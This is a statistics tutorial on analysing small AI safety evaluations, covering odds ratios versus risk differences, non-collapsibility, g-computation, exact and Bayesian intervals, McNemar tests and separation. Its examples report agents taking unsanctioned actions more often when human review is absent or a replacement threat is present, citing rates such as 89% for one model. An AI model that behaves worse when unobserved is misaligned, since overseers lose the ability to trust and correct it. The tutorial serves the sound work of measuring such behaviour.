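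Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, although the first is a fivefold increase. They consider it desirable that the changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% are all about the same size on the log-odds scale, since each roughly doubles the odds.

The 1%-to-5% example is a good argument against relying on differences, but it supports the risk ratio as much as the odds ratio. The odds ratio has an advantage when failure is common. A rise in the failure rate from 96% to 98% halves the pass rate, but the risk ratio is only 1.02. Counting passes instead of failures inverts the odds ratio without changing its strength. In the 40-run example, the odds ratio for passing is 0.26, which is 1/3.78. The risk ratio for passing is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, not 1/2.67. The odds ratio's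 symmetry matters in a study like theirs, where the rates for individual pairings of model and workplace ran from 0% to 99%.

That same range makes one of their captions misleading, where they write that an odds ratio of 2 corresponds loosely to doubling the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. This is accurate enough for the many pairings with rates of a few percent. But Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89% of its samples in one workplace, where doubling the odds would raise the rate only to 94%.

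An effect measured in log-odds can still vary from one setting to another. Adding irrelevant material to the scenario increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and decreased it in Meta's. Action Oversight, the feature corresponding to the review sentence, had a large effect less often than most of the other strategic features, and its direction was less consistent. An odds ratio of 3.78 for one agent in one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence about a different agent.

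### The case for absolute differences

Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how many extra failures to expect. Suppose an operator gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month, and dropping human review multiplies the odds of failure by 4. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks under review, dropping review adds about 290 failures a month. If it fails on 0.01%, dropping review adds about 3, and the operator might well make a different decision even though the odds ratio is the same.

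*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for a large safety evaluation. It tested six models on four benchmarks, with direct prompts and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's calls and tools. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points, which is about one extra unsafe response for every 14 prompts (1 ÷ 0.073). In medicine, this figure of 14 is called the number needed to harm.

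Gringras also decided in advance to treat results within 2 points of each other as equivalent in practice. A scaffold called ReAct lowered safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but inside that margin. An odds ratio can't easily express a margin like this, because a 2-point rise has an odds ratio of 1.08 when it goes from 50% to 52% and 3.06 when it goes from 1% to 3%.

But a 2-point margin would be a poor choice for rare and serious harms. Failure rates of 1% and 2.5% would count as equivalent, though the second means two and a half times as many failures. The margin makes more sense for benchmarks like Gringras's, where unsafe answers were often common. On the test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), only 34% of answers to direct prompts were safe.

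A risk difference also depends on the scenarios and models tested. The figure of 14 applies to Gringras's mix of four benchmarks. On the sycophancy test alone, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 less safe by 16.8 points and Llama 4 safer by 18.8. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first scenarios and had to modify them until some appeared. Differences measured in scenarios modified in this way will usually be much larger than those in ordinary use.

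The odds ratio and the risk difference work best together. Suppose the agent in the 40-run example would fail in 0.1% of reviewed runs once deployed. Applying the odds ratio of 3.78 to that rate gives 0.38% without review. The increase is 0.28 percentage points, or one extra failure in about 360 runs, compared with 25 points, or one in four, in the evaluation. The deployment estimate assumes that the odds ratio is the same in deployment, which the 40 runs cannot confirm, and with so few runs the odds ratio itself is very uncertain. Even so, 0.28 points is a far more sensible estimate for deployment than 25. For the runs tested, the risk difference is the clearest summary.

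### Why the odds ratio changes when scenarios are pooled

Suppose half of an evaluator's scenarios are easy for the agent to handle safely and half are hard, with the same mix in both conditions.

| Scenarios | Reviewed | Unreviewed | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 50% | 4 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Hard | 50% | 80% | 4 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Both together | 35% | 65% | 3.45 | 1.86 | 30 |

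The odds ratio is exactly 4 in both the easy and the hard scenarios, but 3.45 in the pooled data. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) credits its discovery to the paper by Simpson that gave Simpson's paradox its name.

This happens because pooling averages the failure rates, and the odds of an average rate are not the average of the odds. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains this with a graph. For this example, the horizontal axis is the reviewed failure rate and the vertical axis is the unreviewed rate, so each kind of scenario is a point. All points with an odds ratio of 4 lie on a curve that bows upwards. The pooled result lies halfway along the straight line between the easy point and the hard point, which runs below the curve. At a reviewed rate of 35%, the curve is at 68% and the line is at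 65%. Points with the same risk difference lie on a straight line, as do points with the same risk ratio, so pooling scenarios that share either measure doesn't change it.

The pooled risk ratio of 1.86 is a weighted average of 2.5 and 1.6, with weights equal to each kind's share of the failures in reviewed runs, 2/7 and 5/7. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) derive such weights for risk ratios and risk differences and show that none exist in general for odds ratios. Here, the two odds ratios are both 4, so no weights could average them to the pooled value of 3.45.

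*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates how the gap grows as scenarios become more unequal in difficulty. If the reviewed failure rates were 5% and 95% and the odds ratio were still 4 for each kind, the pooled odds ratio would be only 1.38. There is no gap if the condition has no effect on either kind, as *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) notes, so non-collapsibility can make an effect look smaller but cannot create one.

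Confounding is a separate problem. Suppose the evaluator instead runs 30 trials in each condition, and 20 of the unreviewed trials are hard but only 10 of the reviewed ones are. If the agent's failure rates in each kind of scenario are the same as before, it fails 21 of 30 unreviewed trials and 9 of 30 reviewed ones. The pooled odds ratio is then 5.44 and the risk difference is 40 points, both too high because the unreviewed condition got more of the hard scenarios. Analysts often look for confounding by adding a predictor to the model and checking whether the estimate moves. This check can mislead with odds ratios, since the estimate can move from 3.45 to 4 without any confounding.

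Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) report a large gap of this kind in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five language models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Among the questions the models tried to answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The pooled odds ratio is 1.69, but a regression that gave each question its own intercept produced 4.12.

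Sadi and colleagues attribute the gap to large differences in difficulty between questions. The question intercepts had a standard deviation of 2.8 on the log-odds scale, so a question one standard deviation harder than average had 16 times the odds of a wrong answer. A standard approximation for statistical models of this type divides the log of the conditional odds ratio by √(1 + 0.346 × 2.8²), which reduces 4.12 to about 2. The remaining gap between 2 and 1.69 probably comes from missing answers. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on a third of the shortened questions, and the error rates exclude those replies, so the two rates cover somewhat different questions.

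Readers can check the larger odds ratio by hand. In 469 cases, the same model answered both the full and the shortened version of a question. The model was right only on the full version in 97 of these cases, and right only on the shortened version in 20. For matched pairs like these, the conditional odds ratio is 97/20, or 4.85.

Both 4.12 and 1.69 are valid, but they measure different effects. The conditional odds ratio describes how much the missing detail changes the odds for a given question, and the pooled one compares the whole sets of answers. Odds ratios from two evaluations are therefore not directly comparable if the analysts adjusted for different things. The two error rates convey the result more clearly than either odds ratio.

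A small evaluation may not estimate the conditional odds ratio well. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 20 test items and used a statistical model for the pooled comparison, partly because 20 items give little information about how much items vary.

### Turning a fitted model back into a risk difference

An analyst who has adjusted for difficulty has a conditional odds ratio, but may need a difference in failure rates. Standardisation (or g-computation) converts the odds ratio into that difference. The 60 trials with the uneven mix of scenarios show how it works.

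1. Fit a logistic regression with two predictors, the review condition and the scenario's difficulty. Here the intercept is −1.39, the log-odds of failure for an easy reviewed trial, and both slopes are 1.39, which is log 4.
2. Predict the failure probability for all 60 trials as if every one were unreviewed, leaving each trial's difficulty as it was. The 30 easy trials get 50% and the 30 hard ones get 80%, an average of 65%.
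3. Predict again as if every trial were reviewed. The easy trials get 20% and the hard ones 50%, an average of 35%.
4. Subtract one average from the other. The standardised risk difference is 30 points.

In symbols, with zᵢ for the difficulty of trial i and n for the number of trials,

p̂ᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀ − b₁x − b₂zᵢ))

risk difference = (1/n) Σ [p̂ᵢ(1) − p̂ᵢ(0)]

The unadjusted difference was 40 points, and the calculation removed the 10 points that came from the uneven mix. The 40-run example has no second predictor, so every run gets a prediction of 40% and then 15%, which gives the same 25-point difference as before.

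Fitting the logistic model by maximum likelihood makes the predicted failures in each condition add up to the number observed. If the evaluator assigned the conditions at random, the standardised difference from g-computation is therefore close to the truth in large samples, even when the model has the wrong form. The odds ratio from the same model can be wrong in that case, even in large samples.

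Two groups have tested the method in simulated clinical trials as small as many safety evaluations. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of 30 to 150 patients with a yes/no outcome and two other yes/no predictors. The outcome rate was 20% in the control group, and the true difference was 0, 15 or 30 percentage points. These settings are close to the 40-run example. The team generated 50,000 trials for each of 45 combinations of settings.

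The estimated differences were almost unbiased, except in a version that used Firth's method, a penalised form of logistic regression for small samples. Firth's method pulls predictions towards 50% and so understates a real difference. With 30 patients, several common formulas gave standard errors that were too small, so their intervals missed the true difference too often. This problem had mostly gone by 120 patients. When there was a real difference, intervals from a more robust formula by Liu and Xi contained it very close to 95% of the time, as did those from the version with Firth's method.

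Some of the poor coverage may arise because one of the formulas treats the patients in the trial as fixed, whereas Schnuerch and colleagues judged it on how well it described a wider population. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the scenarios tested should choose a formula that accounts for chance in which scenarios were tested.

*On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) examines the effect of using many predictors. The table shows its main results for a yes/no outcome and 50 patients, where the true difference was between 11 and 14 points.

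| Predictors per patient | Approximate number of predictors | Bias of g-computation (points) | Coverage of g-computation | Coverage of the unadjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 or 3 | −0.3 | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 10 | −0.2 | 89.0% | 94.4% |
| 0.3 | 15 | −0.7 | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 20 | −1.2 | 71.9% | 93.0% |
| 0.7 | 35 | −3.3 | 53.3% | 93.5% |

The bias is small unless the number of predictors is extremely large, but the intervals become unreliable with far fewer predictors. With 20 predictors, the average standard error was 7.5 points, while the estimates actually varied by 13.0. A model with that many predictors fits the noise in its own data, so its errors look smaller than they are. Firth's method did not help, and its coverage was 69.5% with 20 predictors. Alene and colleagues got better results from methods that predict each patient's outcome with a model fitted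 to other patients, and the best of these reached about 94% coverage.

An evaluator who adjusted 40 runs for all 12 features that Järviniemi and colleagues studied would have 0.3 predictors per run. At that ratio, a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only about 80% of the time in simulations. With one or two important predictors, g-computation with a robust standard error is a reasonable choice. With more than a handful, the unadjusted difference is safer, provided that the evaluator assigned the conditions at random. It was only slightly less precise in these simulations. With 20 predictors, the unadjusted estimates varied by 14.3 points, compared with 13.0 for g-computation.

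### When an odds ratio describes a cause

Random assignment allows a causal reading of an odds ratio. Järviniemi and colleagues drew the value of each feature at random, so no other property of a sample could vary systematically with, say, a threat to the AI. The odds ratio for that feature therefore estimates the effect of adding the threat in those workplaces. The odds ratio in the 40-run example can be read the same way if the evaluator decided at random which runs would mention review. If the evaluator wrote 20 scenarios with the review sentence and a different 20 without it, differences between the scenarios could explain the gap.

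Even then, the measured effect combines the effects of everything the evaluator changed. Gringras gave the same models largely the same questions with and without each scaffold, so the drop in safety under map-reduce is an effect of that scaffold. But splitting up the task usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and question format alone can change a safety score by 5 to 20 points. The drop therefore doesn't show that delegating a task makes a model less safe in general.

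Leaving out trials after the fact can undo the benefit of a controlled comparison. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models' responses determined which shortened questions counted, because those that drew a request for clarification were left out. Of all prompts, including those the models did not answer, the share that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly when the detail was missing, from 38.5% to 34.5%.

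Comparisons between models need the most caution. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the odds of failure were 9 times as high for Mythos 5 as for GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from that ratio which property of Mythos 5 was responsible, because the models differ in their training, their abilities and much else, and nobody assigned those properties at random. More runs would make such an odds ratio more precise, but they wouldn't identify the cause of the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues had over 600,000 samples and still warn that their findings about differences between models are not conclusive.

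## How wide the interval around an odds ratio is

In the 40-run example, the odds of failure were 3.78 times as high in unreviewed runs as in reviewed ones. That estimate is based on only 11 failures, so the usual 95% interval is wide, running from 0.83 to 17.3. The results are compatible with an agent that fails slightly less often without review, and with one whose odds of failure are about 17 times as high without it.

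### Where the standard error comes from

For a single condition, the observed failure rate has a variance (the square of its standard error) of p(1 − p)/n. When p moves by a small amount, the log-odds move by that amount times 1/[p(1 − p)], which is the slope of the log-odds curve. To get the approximate variance of the log-odds, multiply the variance of the rate by the square of that slope:

p(1 − p)/n × 1/[p(1 − p)]² = 1/[np(1 − p)] = 1/(np) + 1/[n(1 − p)]

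Since np is the expected number of failures and n(1 − p) the expected number of passes, the analyst can put in the observed counts and use 1/failures + 1/passes. The log odds ratio is the difference between two log-odds, and the variances of independent quantities add. The standard error is therefore the square root of the four summed reciprocals:

SE = √(1/8 + 1/12 + 1/3 + 1/17) = √0.600 = 0.775

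The log odds ratio is 1.33, so its Wald interval is 1.33 ± 1.96 × 0.775, or −0.19 to 2.85. Raising e to those powers gives an interval of 0.83 to 17.3 for the odds ratio.

The interval is symmetric around the estimate on the log-odds scale but not on the odds-ratio scale. The lower limit is 3.78 divided by 4.57 and the upper limit is 3.78 multiplied by 4.57, so the lower limit is 3 below the estimate and the upper limit is 13.5 above it. The longer upper side doesn't mean that large effects are more plausible than small ones. Dividing the reviewed odds by the unreviewed odds instead gives an estimate of 0.26 and an interval of 0.058 to 1.21, which contain the same information.

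### The smallest count dominates

The three reviewed failures contribute 0.333 of the 0.600 under the square root, while the 29 passes together contribute only 0.142. If both pass counts were infinite and the failure counts stayed at 8 and 3, the standard error would fall only from 0.775 to 0.677. Doubling the failure counts to 16 and 6, with the passes unchanged, would reduce it to 0.609.

A larger evaluation can therefore have a wider interval. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the odds ratio of 9 between Mythos 5 (9 failures in 43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1 in 35) has a Wald interval of 1.08 to 75. This comparison has almost twice as many runs as the 40-run example, but Sol's single failure accounts for 85% of the variance. If one condition has no failures, the formula is undefined because it includes 1/0.

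### Other intervals for the same odds ratio

The Wald interval assumes that the log-likelihood is a parabola around its peak, which is a rough approximation with so few failures. A profile-likelihood interval uses the actual curve. For each candidate odds ratio, the computer finds the pair of failure rates that has that odds ratio and fits the data best. It keeps the candidate if that pair's log-likelihood is within 1.92 (half of 1.96²) of the maximum. The interval includes an odds ratio of 1, because a shared failure rate of 27.5% gives a log-likelihood 1.61 below the maximum. At the upper limit, 20.1, the best-fitting rates are 4.8% and 50.2%.

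Fisher's exact test, which takes the total of 11 failures as fixed, gives another interval. If the true odds ratio is ψ, the probability that k of them fall in unreviewed runs is proportional to

C(20, k) × C(20, 11 − k) × ψᵏ

*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) explains that when the total number of failures is fixed, the distribution of their split between the two groups depends on the two failure rates only through the odds ratio, ψ. The lower limit is the value of ψ at which 8 or more unreviewed failures would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which 8 or fewer would. A less strict variant, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed split.

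A Bayesian analyst can start with a uniform prior for each failure rate, draw many pairs of rates from the two posterior distributions, calculate the odds ratio for each pair, and use the middle 95% of those ratios as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues publish a few lines of Python that do this with 2,000 draws. That is too few here, because the upper limit would vary by about 5% between runs, and more draws take almost no extra computing time.

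The last column of the table shows the same intervals after one reviewed run has changed from a failure to a pass.

| Method | 8 failures against 3 | 8 failures against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 3.78 | 6.0 |
| Wald | 0.83 to 17.3 | 1.08 to 33 |
| Profile likelihood | 0.89 to 20.1 | 1.24 to 45 |
| Fisher, inverted | 0.69 to 25.9 | 0.92 to 65 |
| Fisher, mid-p | 0.82 to 20.1 | 1.10 to 45 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.85 to 15.2 | 1.13 to 27 |

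### The interval for the risk difference

The failure rates differed by 25 percentage points. A Wald interval for that difference runs from −1.6 to +51.6 points, but it has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, calculated the difference interval's coverage exactly and found that it is below the stated level at almost every combination of true rates.

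Robert Newcombe's 1998 method combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates. These are 21.9% to 61.3% for unreviewed runs and 5.2% to 36.0% for reviewed ones. The difference is smallest when the unreviewed rate is near the bottom of its interval and the reviewed rate is near the top of its own, so the lower limit uses those two distances from the observed rates:

25 − √[(40 − 21.88)² + (36.04 − 15)²] = 25 − 27.8 = −2.8

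The upper limit uses the other two distances:

25 + √[(61.34 − 40)² + (15 − 5.24)²] = 25 + 23.5 = +48.5

This method gives an interval of about −3 to +48 points and is a good default for a small evaluation. Subtracting the opposite ends of the two Wilson intervals would give −14 to +56 points, which is too wide because it assumes both rates are at those extremes at the same time.

Mohammed objects that Newcombe's method only combines two intervals, each computed for one rate alone, and proposes an interval that assumes the largest variance consistent with each candidate difference between the rates. In the example, this interval runs from −6 to +52 percentage points. Under the normal approximation, its coverage never falls below the stated level, but it is needlessly wide when both rates are close to 0% or 100%, so it is poorly suited to evaluations where failures are rare.

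Fay and Hunsberger recommend "melded" intervals to readers who want an interval for the difference that agrees with Fisher's test. These intervals combine the Clopper–Pearson limits for the two rates. Here, the melded interval is about −7 to +53 points.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer and colleagues extended their single-rate simulations to comparisons of two independent models, with the same sample sizes for each model. With few trials, the Wald interval for the difference contained the true value far less often than it should. Replacing 1.96 with a multiplier from the t-distribution improved coverage, but the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide with the smallest samples. The inverted Fisher interval for the odds ratio contained the true value too often, as its guarantee suggests. The Bayesian intervals had close to the stated coverage for both the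 difference and the odds ratio at every sample size.

Fisher intervals had no upper limit 17% of the time with 10 trials per model and 6.5% of the time with 30. This happens when one model always succeeds or the other never does.

Drawing the true rates uniformly favours the Bayesian method, as it does for a single rate. In reruns with other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at or above that of the Wald interval. The paper recommends the Bayesian method for small comparisons, partly because standard Python libraries lack Newcombe's method. This is a weak reason to avoid Newcombe's method, since its formula fits on two lines.

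These simulations leave out the Wald interval for the odds ratio, the one most readers of a logistic regression will see. The paper treats it as unavailable because the odds ratio is not a simple average, but the slope calculation used above (the delta method) gives one, and the paper uses the same method for a different metric. Since the simulations didn't test this interval, the paper's poor results for Wald intervals for differences don't directly apply to it. *A New Confidence Interval for Odds Ratio* (2019) does report that the approximate intervals in the literature can fall below their stated coverage, and it derives another exact interval whose coverage is always at least the stated level.

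### What one changed outcome does

If the evaluator rereads the transcripts and decides that one reviewed failure was really a pass, the counts become 8 against 2, the odds ratio rises from 3.78 to 6.0, and the Wald interval moves from 0.83–17.3 to 1.08–33. An analyst who checks only whether the interval includes 1 would now report an effect of review, even though Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.065, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

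| Reviewed failures | Odds ratio | Wald p | Likelihood-ratio p | Fisher mid-p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.78 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.065 |

Each change of one run in 40 cuts every p-value by about half or more, although the evidence barely changes. The two Wald intervals overlap from 1.08 to 17.3, and they do not justify very different decisions.

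Oddly, adding a trial can also raise the p-value whether the trial succeeds or fails. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, one exact test gives a p-value of 0.0496 when comparing 5 successes in 9 with 7 in 7. An eighth trial in the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if it succeeds and to 0.172 if it fails.

### Why the methods disagree

Most of the gap between Fisher's test and the others comes from the small number of possible results. With 10 failures in total and 20 runs per condition, an 8–2 split has a p-value of 0.065, and the next possible split, 9–1, has a p-value of 0.008. An evaluator who uses a 5% cutoff will therefore raise a false alarm only 0.8% of the time. The test is far stricter than the 5% cutoff implies, and the mid-p version exists to correct this.

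As Bowyer and colleagues note, Altham proved in 1969 that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. In the original 8–3 data, those priors add one imaginary pass to the unreviewed runs and one imaginary failure to the reviewed runs, which narrows the gap. The probability that the unreviewed failure rate is truly lower is then 7.8%, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value, compared with 4.3% under uniform priors.

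Software defaults can also make the p-value and the interval disagree. Fisher's test can be made two-sided by doubling the smaller tail or by adding up the probabilities of every split that is no more probable than the observed one. Fay and Hunsberger found that R and SAS by default calculate the p-value by adding up splits but derive the interval from the tails, so a p-value under 0.05 can appear next to an interval that includes 1. Both methods give the same p-value when the conditions have equal numbers of runs, as in the 40-run example. They differ for AISI's 9 in 43 against 1 in 35, where adding up splits gives 0.020 and doubling gives 0.034.

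No method has every desirable property. Fay and Hunsberger recommend exact intervals with equal error on each side when a guarantee matters. For more power, they suggest an exact test that does not fix the total number of failures, and they consider mid-p good enough when a strict guarantee isn't vital. Most small safety evaluations don't need a strict guarantee, so mid-p, profile-likelihood and Bayesian intervals are all reasonable for the odds ratio.

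It matters more that the evaluator chooses a test before seeing the results. Someone who runs all four tests on the 8–2 data and reports the smallest p-value is more likely to raise a false alarm than someone who runs only one. If reasonable methods lead to different conclusions, the evaluation has too few failures to settle the question, and the honest thing to report is the estimate with its whole interval.

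### When both conditions use the same scenarios

The calculations so far assume that the reviewed and unreviewed runs are independent. Many evaluators instead run each scenario under both conditions, which removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. Suppose the evaluator had written 20 scenarios and run each one twice, again with 8 unreviewed and 3 reviewed failures. The pairs might look like this:

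| | Reviewed run fails | Reviewed run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed run fails | 2 | 6 |
| Unreviewed run passes | 1 | 11 |

In 13 scenarios the agent did the same thing in both conditions, so these do not help show which condition is worse. The other seven are discordant pairs, which split 6 to 1.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If review made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 is

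2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷ = 0.125

The conditional odds ratio, which compares the two conditions within a scenario, is 6/1, or 6. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* describes a confidence interval for this ratio, also calculated on the log scale. The standard error is √(1/6 + 1/1) = 1.08, and the interval is 0.72 to 50. For the difference in failure rates, the usual formula gives a standard error of 12.0 percentage points with pairing and 13.6 without, so pairing made the estimate slightly more precise.

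An analyst can't do a paired analysis with the totals alone. If no scenario had failed under both conditions, the discordant pairs would have split 8 to 3, with a p-value of 0.23. If all three scenarios that failed under review had also failed without it, the split would have been 5 to 0, with a p-value of 0.06. The evaluator therefore has to record which runs used the same scenario.

The exact McNemar test is too strict for the same reason as Fisher's. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and strength of pairing in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. With 10 to 30 pairs and a 5% cutoff, the exact test had an average false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The mid-p version averaged 2.1% and did not exceed 5% in any combination. The simple normal approximation, which divides the difference between the discordant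 counts by the square root of their sum, averaged 3.5% and went no higher than 5.4% at any sample size.

Fagerland and colleagues give an example about as large as a small evaluation, in which 7 of 21 children developed a breathing abnormality after a stem cell transplant and 1 lost it. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, and mid-p gives 0.039. They advise against ever using the exact test, and *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing clinical AI models, also says that mid-p is often the better choice in small to moderate samples. For the 6–1 split above, mid-p gives 0.07.

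AI researchers still use the exact version. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared standard models with versions that other people had modified to refuse less. Each model attempted 30 security tasks with five random seeds, giving 150 pairs per comparison. The outcome was task success, not an unsafe act. The modified Gemma 31B succeeded 21 times and the standard one once (p = 0.00001). For Qwen2.5-Coder, the modified model succeeded 3 times and the standard one 8 times (p = 0.18).

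That second p-value matches a 7-to-2 split among the discordant pairs, so only nine of the 150 pairs could show a difference. Each task supplied five of the pairs, which the test does not account for. David and Gervais checked their success gaps with a separate test that keeps each task's runs together.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend calculating the interval around a paired difference with a Bayesian model that has two success rates and a correlation between them. In their simulations, the other kinds of interval performed badly when there were few pairs. They consider the unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable substitute, and it is much easier to calculate.

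### PresenceBench: 6 failures against 1

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give better help when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or overloaded the person is. In one condition, the model received that description and instructions for adapting its response, while in the baseline it received neither. Human raters also checked whether responses met a minimum standard of safety. In one scenario, the user reports sudden weakness on one side and trouble speaking, and a response fails if it suggests waiting instead of seeking emergency care.

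Six of 72 cases failed with the description and instructions, compared with 1 of 72 in the baseline condition. The risk difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval of −0.6 to +15.7, and the p-value from Fisher's test is 0.116. The Holm correction, which accounts for multiple comparisons, raises the p-value to 0.579.

PresenceBench's odds ratio is 6.45, with a Wald interval of 0.76 to 55. This interval is much wider than the one in the invented example, even though PresenceBench had 144 cases in these two conditions and the example had only 40 runs. The single baseline failure accounts for 84% of the variance of the log odds ratio. Fisher's p-value would have been 0.028 if that case had passed and 0.28 if one more baseline case had failed.

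Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call the result a "sparse observed imbalance, not an attributable effect" and describe it as hypothesis-generating. They don't claim that the instructions reduce or improve safety. The wording is mostly good, and they report the counts, the difference and the interval, so readers can judge for themselves. "Not an attributable effect" is the weakest part, because a hurried reader could take it to mean that there is no effect. The interval extends to almost 16 points, or about one extra unsafe response per six cases, and a developer would want to rule out an increase that large before shipping those instructions.

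## What happens when one condition has no failures

Suppose the agent in the 40-run example fails 8 of its 20 unreviewed runs, as before, but none of its 20 reviewed ones. The evidence that review matters is much stronger than it was with 8 failures against 3. But the odds of failure in reviewed runs are 0/20, so the odds ratio has a zero in its denominator and the standard error formula includes 1/0.

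### Why no finite slope fits best

With no reviewed failures, the likelihood is

L = p₁⁸ (1 − p₁)¹² × (1 − p₀)²⁰

The unreviewed part peaks at p₁ = 40%, as before. The reviewed part keeps rising as p₀ falls towards 0, but p₀ can't reach 0 in a logistic model with finite coefficients. In the table, the unreviewed rate stays at 40% while the slope increases.

| Slope b₁ | Odds ratio | Reviewed failure rate | Probability of 20 clean reviewed runs |
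|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.3% | 18% |
| 4 | 55 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 6 | 403 | 0.16% | 96.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.022% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.003% | 99.94% |

The fit keeps improving slightly as the slope grows, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. The agent may still sometimes fail under review. Chang (2026) argues in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that finite data can support the claim that a probability is close to zero, but not that it is exactly zero. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

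Software usually prints a finite estimate anyway. The fitting program raises the likelihood in steps and stops when the improvement becomes tiny, so the estimate depends on the stopping rule. On these data, R's standard function (glm) stops at a slope of 19.2 with a standard error of about 2,400. It gives no warning, and the Wald p-value is 0.99. An analyst who read only that line of output would report no evidence that review matters.

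Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, report the same problem with basketball results. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, and the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17. R estimated the difference in team strength as −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97, again without a warning, and the Wald test showed no apparent difference between the teams.

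A very large standard error is therefore a useful warning sign. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends it as a simple and robust check. Exact checks are also available, such as the one in the R package brglm2.

### Complete and quasi-complete separation

Statisticians call this problem separation. In 1984, Albert and Anderson sorted datasets into three kinds, and Kosmidis and Firth restate the definitions. Each definition depends on whether some weighted sum of the predictors, plus a constant, can separate the failures from the passes.

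- Complete separation: some weighted sum is positive for every failure and negative for every pass.
- Quasi-complete separation: no sum splits them completely, but some sum is never negative for a failure and never positive for a pass, and is not zero for every trial.
- Overlap: no such sum exists.

Albert and Anderson proved that the maximum likelihood estimates are all finite only when the data overlap. In the new example, x − 1 equals 0 for unreviewed runs and −1 for reviewed ones. All eight failures have a value of 0 and every pass has a value of 0 or −1, so the separation is quasi-complete. It would be complete if all 20 unreviewed runs had failed.

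Separation can also come from a combination of predictors, even when none of them produces it alone. Suppose the evaluator varies both review and a threat to replace the agent, with ten runs in each cell.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0 of 10 fail | 2 of 10 fail |
| Unreviewed | 3 of 10 fail | 10 of 10 fail |

The agent failed 2 of 20 reviewed runs and 13 of 20 unreviewed runs. Grouped by threat instead, the same runs include 3 failures in 20 without a threat and 12 in 20 with one. None of these four counts is 0 or 20, but none of the reviewed runs without a threat failed, and all of the unreviewed runs with a threat did. As a result, a model that adds the effects of review and threat gives infinite estimates for both slopes.

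*An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* identifies strong effects and too little information as two main causes of separation. A small evaluation of a safeguard that works well has both, since the safeguard has a strong effect and the small sample provides little information.

### The Hauck–Donner effect

Wald tests start to go wrong before any count reaches zero. The table again uses 3 failures in 20 reviewed runs, and assumes that the unreviewed runs nearly always fail. Its last column gives the square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic, which puts the statistic on the same scale as the Wald z (the log odds ratio divided by its standard error).

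| Unreviewed failures in 20 | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Wald z | Likelihood-ratio z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3.47 | 0.89 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| 18 | 3.93 | 0.97 | 4.04 | 5.04 |
| 19 | 4.68 | 1.20 | 3.89 | 5.50 |
| 20 | infinite | infinite | about 0.01 in R | 6.14 |

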